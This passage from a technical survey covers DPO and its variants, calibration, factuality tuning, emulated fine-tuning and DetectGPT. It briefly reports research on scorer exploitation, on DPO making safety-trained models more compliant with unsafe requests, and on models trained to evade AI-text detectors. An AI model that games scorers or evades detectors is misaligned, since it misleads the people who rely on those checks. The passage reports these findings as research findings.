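Mitchell's conservative DPO has not done very well in tests. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in an IMDb task like the original one. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO had an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Their own version, which *subtracts* the swapped term and rescales the result, scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. Unlike Mitchell's loss, theirs equals the loss on the true labels when averaged over random flips. But it requires knowing or tuning the error rate, and real raters' mistakes are probably less random than these flips.

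Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) confirmed much of the theory in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*. For a simplified case, they proved that DPO's margin grows without limit but at a slowing rate, that IPO's margin settles at its target, and that flipped labels cap DPO's margin at the same log[(1 − ε)/ε]. In real training runs, the caps were much higher than the formula implies. With 10% of labels flipped, the implicit-reward margin reached about 9.7, while the formula gives 2.20. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the many pairs that share the same weights.

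They also compared the methods on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the answer's length.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
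| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

Mitchell modified DPO by adding label smoothing. This lowered DPO's average score by about a point but helped SimPO, perhaps because DPO's reference model already limits the margins. So Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues were right about the mathematics, but bounding the margin has not improved DPO, at least on these benchmarks. The differences are also small, with plain supervised fine-tuning scoring within two points of DPO on all three models.

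### When preferred answers become less likely

In practice, both answers often lose probability, as in the second half of the worked example. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert shows a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the margin widened while the preferred answers' log-probability drifted down.

A drop in the preferred answer's probability can be harmless. According to the formula for π*, the ideal RLHF policy also lowers the probability of any answer whose reward is below β log Z(x), even if it is the better of two poor answers. Whether the drop is harmful depends on which answers gain the lost probability, and the DPO loss has no term for answers outside the pair.

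Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can shift probability to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one. They found that using DPO to train a model to refuse unsafe requests could make it less safe. The cause was pairs of answers that the model represents in similar ways. If both answers are refusals, for example, lowering the probability of the worse one can also lower that of the better one, and the model may become more likely to comply. They devised a score for this similarity, and removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the problem. This remedy is practical, but developers have to inspect the data because the problem does not show up in the training loss.

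The loss can also fall while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −30 and the other −20. After the changes in the first half of the worked example, these become −28 and −23. The loss has fallen to 0.474, yet the model is still about 150 times more likely to give the answer that raters rejected. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives higher probability to the answers that people prefer, and argue that this condition often fails in practice. They propose adding constraints to the RLHF objective to guarantee that it holds. The problem comes partly from the objective that both methods share, because π* is also a reweighting of the reference model's probabilities and can inherit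 a strong bias from them.

### Fixed data and the comparison with PPO

Unlike PPO, DPO with a fixed set of comparisons gives the policy no feedback on new kinds of mistakes that it begins to make.

Developers can fix this by running DPO in rounds. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an iterative version in which the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The study found that a separately trained preference model judged these new answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. But using a separate model brings back one of the parts that DPO removed. It also doesn't fully solve the problem because, as *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, the model has to be trained on the same noisy comparisons.

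Two studies in 2024 compared DPO with carefully tuned PPO, and both favored PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Shusheng Xu and colleagues, found PPO ahead on every task they tried, including difficult programming problems. They also argued that DPO can favor answers that appear nowhere in its data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Hamish Ivison and colleagues, found a smaller advantage for PPO and a larger effect from the quality of the preference data. Together, the studies suggest that the 2023 results came from comparing DPO with poorly tuned PPO. The practical case for DPO remains, since a small gain may not be worth the extra engineering PPO requires, and better data helps either method.

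DPO's advantage in simplicity has also shrunk. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as GRPO and RLOO, that don't use the extra network PPO trains to estimate future reward.

### Adoption

DPO came out in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF and most openly available chat models had only supervised fine-tuning. According to Lambert, people didn't find data and settings that worked until the fall. Zephyr-Beta, from Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, then prompted a lot of open research on preference training.

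Most of these recipes replaced human raters with a strong language model. UltraFeedback, a large public set of preferences labeled by AI, was an early example. Mitchell co-wrote a skeptical study, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), led by Archit Sharma. Many recipes used a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, to write the answers for supervised fine-tuning and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, to judge preferences. The team found that this mismatch explained nearly all of the gain from the preference stage. Supervised fine-tuning alone, using answers from GPT-4, did better than the existing two-stage recipes. The gain also varied a lot with the base model and the judge. Some of the improvement credited to DPO in 2023 therefore probably came from using GPT-4.

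Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check has displaced DPO from the center of post-training. The program can check the solution to a math problem or run tests on code, so no rater is needed, and the policy can learn from millions of its own attempts. Tülu 3, released in late 2024, used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning.

DPO still has a place in that sequence. Lambert lists several models from 2025 that use it:

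- Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 apply DPO to written-out reasoning after supervised fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, the developers paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from one of 0.6 billion, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer.
- NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combines DPO with a related method in one offline stage.
- Liquid AI's LFM2 uses a length-adjusted DPO on partly fresh data before a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

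Researchers also use DPO where trial and error is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent that must run long series of searches, using about 21,000 preference pairs instead of live searches during training. A language model scored the agent's recorded attempts, and the pairs matched the best attempts with the worst.

Lambert thinks DPO is a dependable way to get a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the resources for methods that can produce better models. These laboratories publish few details of their training, so it is hard to know how much they still use DPO. DPO remains a sensible first choice for a small team with a fixed set of comparisons and no reliable way to check answers by program, provided the team tests what the model writes rather than relying on the margin.

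## Using a model's own probabilities: factuality, calibration, emulated fine-tuning and text detection

DPO trains a model by changing the log-probabilities of its answers. Several of Mitchell's other papers use the probabilities a model already has. When a chatbot answers "Paris" to a question about where Yo-Yo Ma was born, the user can't see whether the model gave that word a probability of 0.95 or 0.4. Knowing the probability could help a user decide whether to trust the answer and help a developer train a more accurate model.

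### Asking for confidence in words

This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Large base models come fairly close on short factual questions. Preference training often makes calibration worse, because it pushes probability toward the answer raters like best, however likely that answer is to be correct. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for Llama-2-70B, then tried asking the model how confident it was instead of using its probabilities.

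In the basic prompt, the team asked the model for its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. In other versions, they asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, or for a phrase such as "likely", which they converted to a number using a survey of 123 people. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, so for comparison the team sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often the most common one appeared. The questions were 1,000 from TriviaQA (trivia), 1,000 from SciQ (science exams) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

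Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, so zero is perfect. Each cell below gives the error for the sampled probabilities, then for stated probabilities with four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
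| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.075 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.432 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |

The stated probabilities were better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Much of the gain came from asking for several guesses. With only one guess, both Claude models' stated probabilities were worse on SciQ than their sampled ones. Psychologists have found that people, too, become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not help.

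A confidence score can have low calibration error without being useful. Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always claims 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. So the team also measured how accurate each model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about. On TriviaQA, sampled answers separated right from wrong better than stated confidence did for Claude 1 (0.915 versus 0.814) and Llama-2 (0.865 versus 0.816). All five models remained badly overconfident on TruthfulQA. The study covered only short factual questions, and its models are now several generations old.

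A model's probabilities can also help resolve contradictions among its answers. The question-answering model Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD to fix such errors without further training. The method collects candidate answers to a batch of questions and their probabilities. A second model estimates which answers imply or contradict each other, and a solver looks for the set that best combines high probability with few contradictions. On yes-or-no questions about animals and other things, this raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of a 3-billion-parameter Macaw model from 0.855 to 0.931.

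### Factuality tuning

Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography. To avoid this cost, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, generated preference pairs automatically:

1. The model writes ten short biographies of each person, or six answers to each medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
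3. A program scores every claim. In the reference version, a small fact-checking model decides whether the Wikipedia article supports it. In the confidence version, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, and the score is the share of the most common answer.
4. For each pair of texts on the same prompt, the one with the higher average score becomes the preferred answer.
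5. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set provided up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels. In the confidence version, an ambiguous question can make the model look unsure. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split its answers between "cello" and "basketball", while "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" would not. The confidence score measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether those answers agree with the original claim, so a biography with the wrong birth year would still score well if the model gave the right year in all 20 samples.

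The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for models based on Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-chat is Meta's own RLHF model.

| Model | Biographies: right / wrong | Share right | Medical: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Reference version | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
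| Confidence version | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

The reference version's error rate was 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. The same automatic scorer was used for both training and evaluation, so the team also hired people to check answers from a Llama-1 model. These reviewers rated 85% of its claims in biographies as accurate, up from 58% before factuality tuning, which suggests that the model had not just learned to exploit the scorer.

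The confidence version is more interesting because it needs no reference text, but its results are weaker. Its biographies contained about 13 claims each, compared with 17 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 from Llama-2-chat, so part of its improvement came from saying less. The scoring allows this because a biography with one safe claim gets full marks. On medical questions with Llama-1, the confidence version increased the number of wrong claims from 6.3 to 6.9. Confidence scores also can't be used to detect errors the model makes consistently, since a popular myth repeated in all 20 samples gets the highest possible score. These experiments used only 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on 59 people and 50 medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages.

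Later studies support training on a model's own answers. *FLAME* (2024) compared this with training on more accurate biographies, which a model had written with the help of retrieved documents. Supervised fine-tuning on these biographies made the model *less* factual, and using them in DPO made it worse still. DPO on the model's own answers, ranked by factual accuracy, made it more factual. This is probably because training on facts the model never learned teaches it to state things it has no basis for. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) also found that a model's internal beliefs can improve factuality, in work on biographies, plot summaries and medical terms. A preferred answer can still contain false sentences, which ordinary DPO reinforces along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore scores factuality at a finer level and leaves the false sentences out.

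### Why models still guess

Models may have usable information about their own uncertainty, yet they often give wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward guessing. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right and the test counts only correct answers, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages −0.6 points, and it scores better than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the major existing benchmarks, because adding new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

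Preference training can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and both RLHF and DPO pass this bias on to the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a more pessimistic argument, a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But the proof does not show how often a model must be wrong on the questions people actually ask.

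Recent measurements suggest that models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a factual benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. At its launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

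Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was only 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score, 54, with about 59% of the questions answered correctly and about 5% wrongly. Knowing more facts and declining to guess seem to be separate abilities. The benchmark cannot show which training methods produced the difference.

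### Emulated fine-tuning

One can calculate the log-ratio in DPO's implicit reward for any fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, even if DPO played no part in the training. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) treated this ratio as a record of what fine-tuning had changed, and applied it to a model of a different size. For each next token, the emulated model's probability is proportional to

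p_large base × (p_small tuned / p_small base).

In log-probabilities, this means adding the small model's fine-tuning log-ratio to the large base model's log-probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the large base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Fine-tuning raised the small model's probability for A from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowered its probability for B from 0.7 to 0.4. The ratios are 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, and multiplying each by 0.5 gives 1.00 and 0.29. Dividing by their sum, 1.29, gives A a probability of 0.78 and B 0.22.

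The team uses the example of a question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace. A small base model spreads its probability over cities and years, and fine-tuning shifts it toward cities, though not necessarily the right one. The ratio therefore favors cities in general, and the large base model supplies the knowledge of which city is correct.

This let the team vary the scale of pretraining and fine-tuning separately. They used three model families, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 conversational prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum. Larger-scale pretraining mostly improved factuality, and larger-scale fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Combining a large base model with small-scale fine-tuning gave nearly 70% of the factuality gain from the large fine-tuned model. These results fit the common view that models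 acquire knowledge in pretraining and learn how to use it in fine-tuning.

The factuality scores are open to some doubt. On 100 answers, about half of which contained an error, GPT-4 and hired human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer had one. When the researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, so the raters may have been less reliable than GPT-4.

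Emulated fine-tuning can also blend behaviors without retraining. The team used DPO to train one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed their log-ratios in different proportions during generation. This produced a smooth trade-off between the two qualities, and adding a 70-billion-parameter base model improved results across the whole range. The method has to run three models for each token, but the large base model substantially changed the small tuned model's predictions on only a few tokens. The team made generation about 2.5 times faster by having the small model draft several tokens for the others to check together.

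### The implicit reward as a scorer

Other researchers have used the implicit reward to judge answers. Like a log-probability, the implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

r̂(x, y) = Σ β log[π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Adding up only the tokens in one line of a mathematical solution gives a score for that line. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), Lifan Yuan and colleagues used this to train step-by-step scorers with labels only for whether the whole solution was correct. Such scores are attractive because people otherwise have to label each step by hand, or a model has to attempt many completions from each one.

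The implicit reward seems to generalize less well than a separate reward model. In 2024, Yong Lin and colleagues found that the two were similarly accurate on data like the training set, but on five kinds of unfamiliar data the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate in the worst case. In 2025, Noam Razin and colleagues traced the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on the specific tokens in an answer. A paraphrase of a good answer uses different tokens, and training may not have raised their probabilities. A language model can represent any reward function, but it may not learn a good one from limited data. Developers who need to score unfamiliar answers have good reason to train a separate reward model.

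### DetectGPT

A model's log-probabilities can also help to identify text that the model wrote. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests whether small changes to a passage lower its log-probability. Rewording the model's own text usually does, because a model tends to generate wordings that have a higher probability than similar alternatives, while rewording a person's text may raise or lower it. A high log-probability alone doesn't show that the model wrote a passage, since a simple passage by a person may also have one.

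DetectGPT hides random two-word spans until it has covered 15% of the words, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. After making about 100 such versions x̃, it calculates

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

and divides this by the standard deviation of the versions' log-probabilities. A large result is a sign of machine text. If a passage has a log-probability of −300 and its rewrites average −320 with a standard deviation of 8, the score is 2.5. Mathematically, d estimates how sharply the log-probability curves downward around the passage.

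To test DetectGPT on fake news, Mitchell and colleagues had models continue real news articles from their first 30 tokens. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written passage above a random human-written one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On articles by the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT scored 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training. It scored only 0.79 on Wikipedia-style paragraphs by the same model. Detectors trained on examples of machine text matched DetectGPT on English news but failed on German, while DetectGPT's performance hardly changed.

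These results depend on having the log-probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and detection got worse when the team scored the passage with a different model. Making and scoring 100 rewrites is also slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) is faster because it compares the passage's tokens with alternatives the model might have chosen at each point, instead of rewriting the passage.

### Whether detection can be reliable

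Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that detection must fail as models improve. They proved that no detector's AUROC can exceed

1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of human and machine text differ. If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.68, and if it is zero, detection is pure chance. They also showed that paraphrasing can defeat existing detectors.

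The DetectGPT team replied that their method still worked on the largest models then available to the public, so the distance between human and model text might not shrink as models grow. Preference training might even widen it, because such training does not aim to imitate human writing. DetectGPT's AUROC on news articles by the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was 0.84, well above chance but lower than for the smaller models. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues added in 2023 that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough text. This helps much more with a social media account that posts every day than with a single essay.

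The mathematical limit matters less in practice if people can evade detectors. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) found that models can learn to evade detectors, including ones they were not trained against. They advised against continuing to rely on such tools.

There is still no consensus on whether detectors are ready for real use, and their accuracy varies widely with the type of text. DetectGPT is hard to apply to the strongest models of 2026 because their developers do not release the weights needed to calculate exact log-probabilities. Watermarking slightly biases a model's word choices to leave a detectable pattern, so it does not rely on natural differences between human and machine text. However, it requires the developer's cooperation and can fail after heavy paraphrasing. A detector with a high AUROC can still produce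 many false accusations, depending on where the user sets the threshold. A detector's score may justify a closer look at an essay, but it does not prove that a student cheated.
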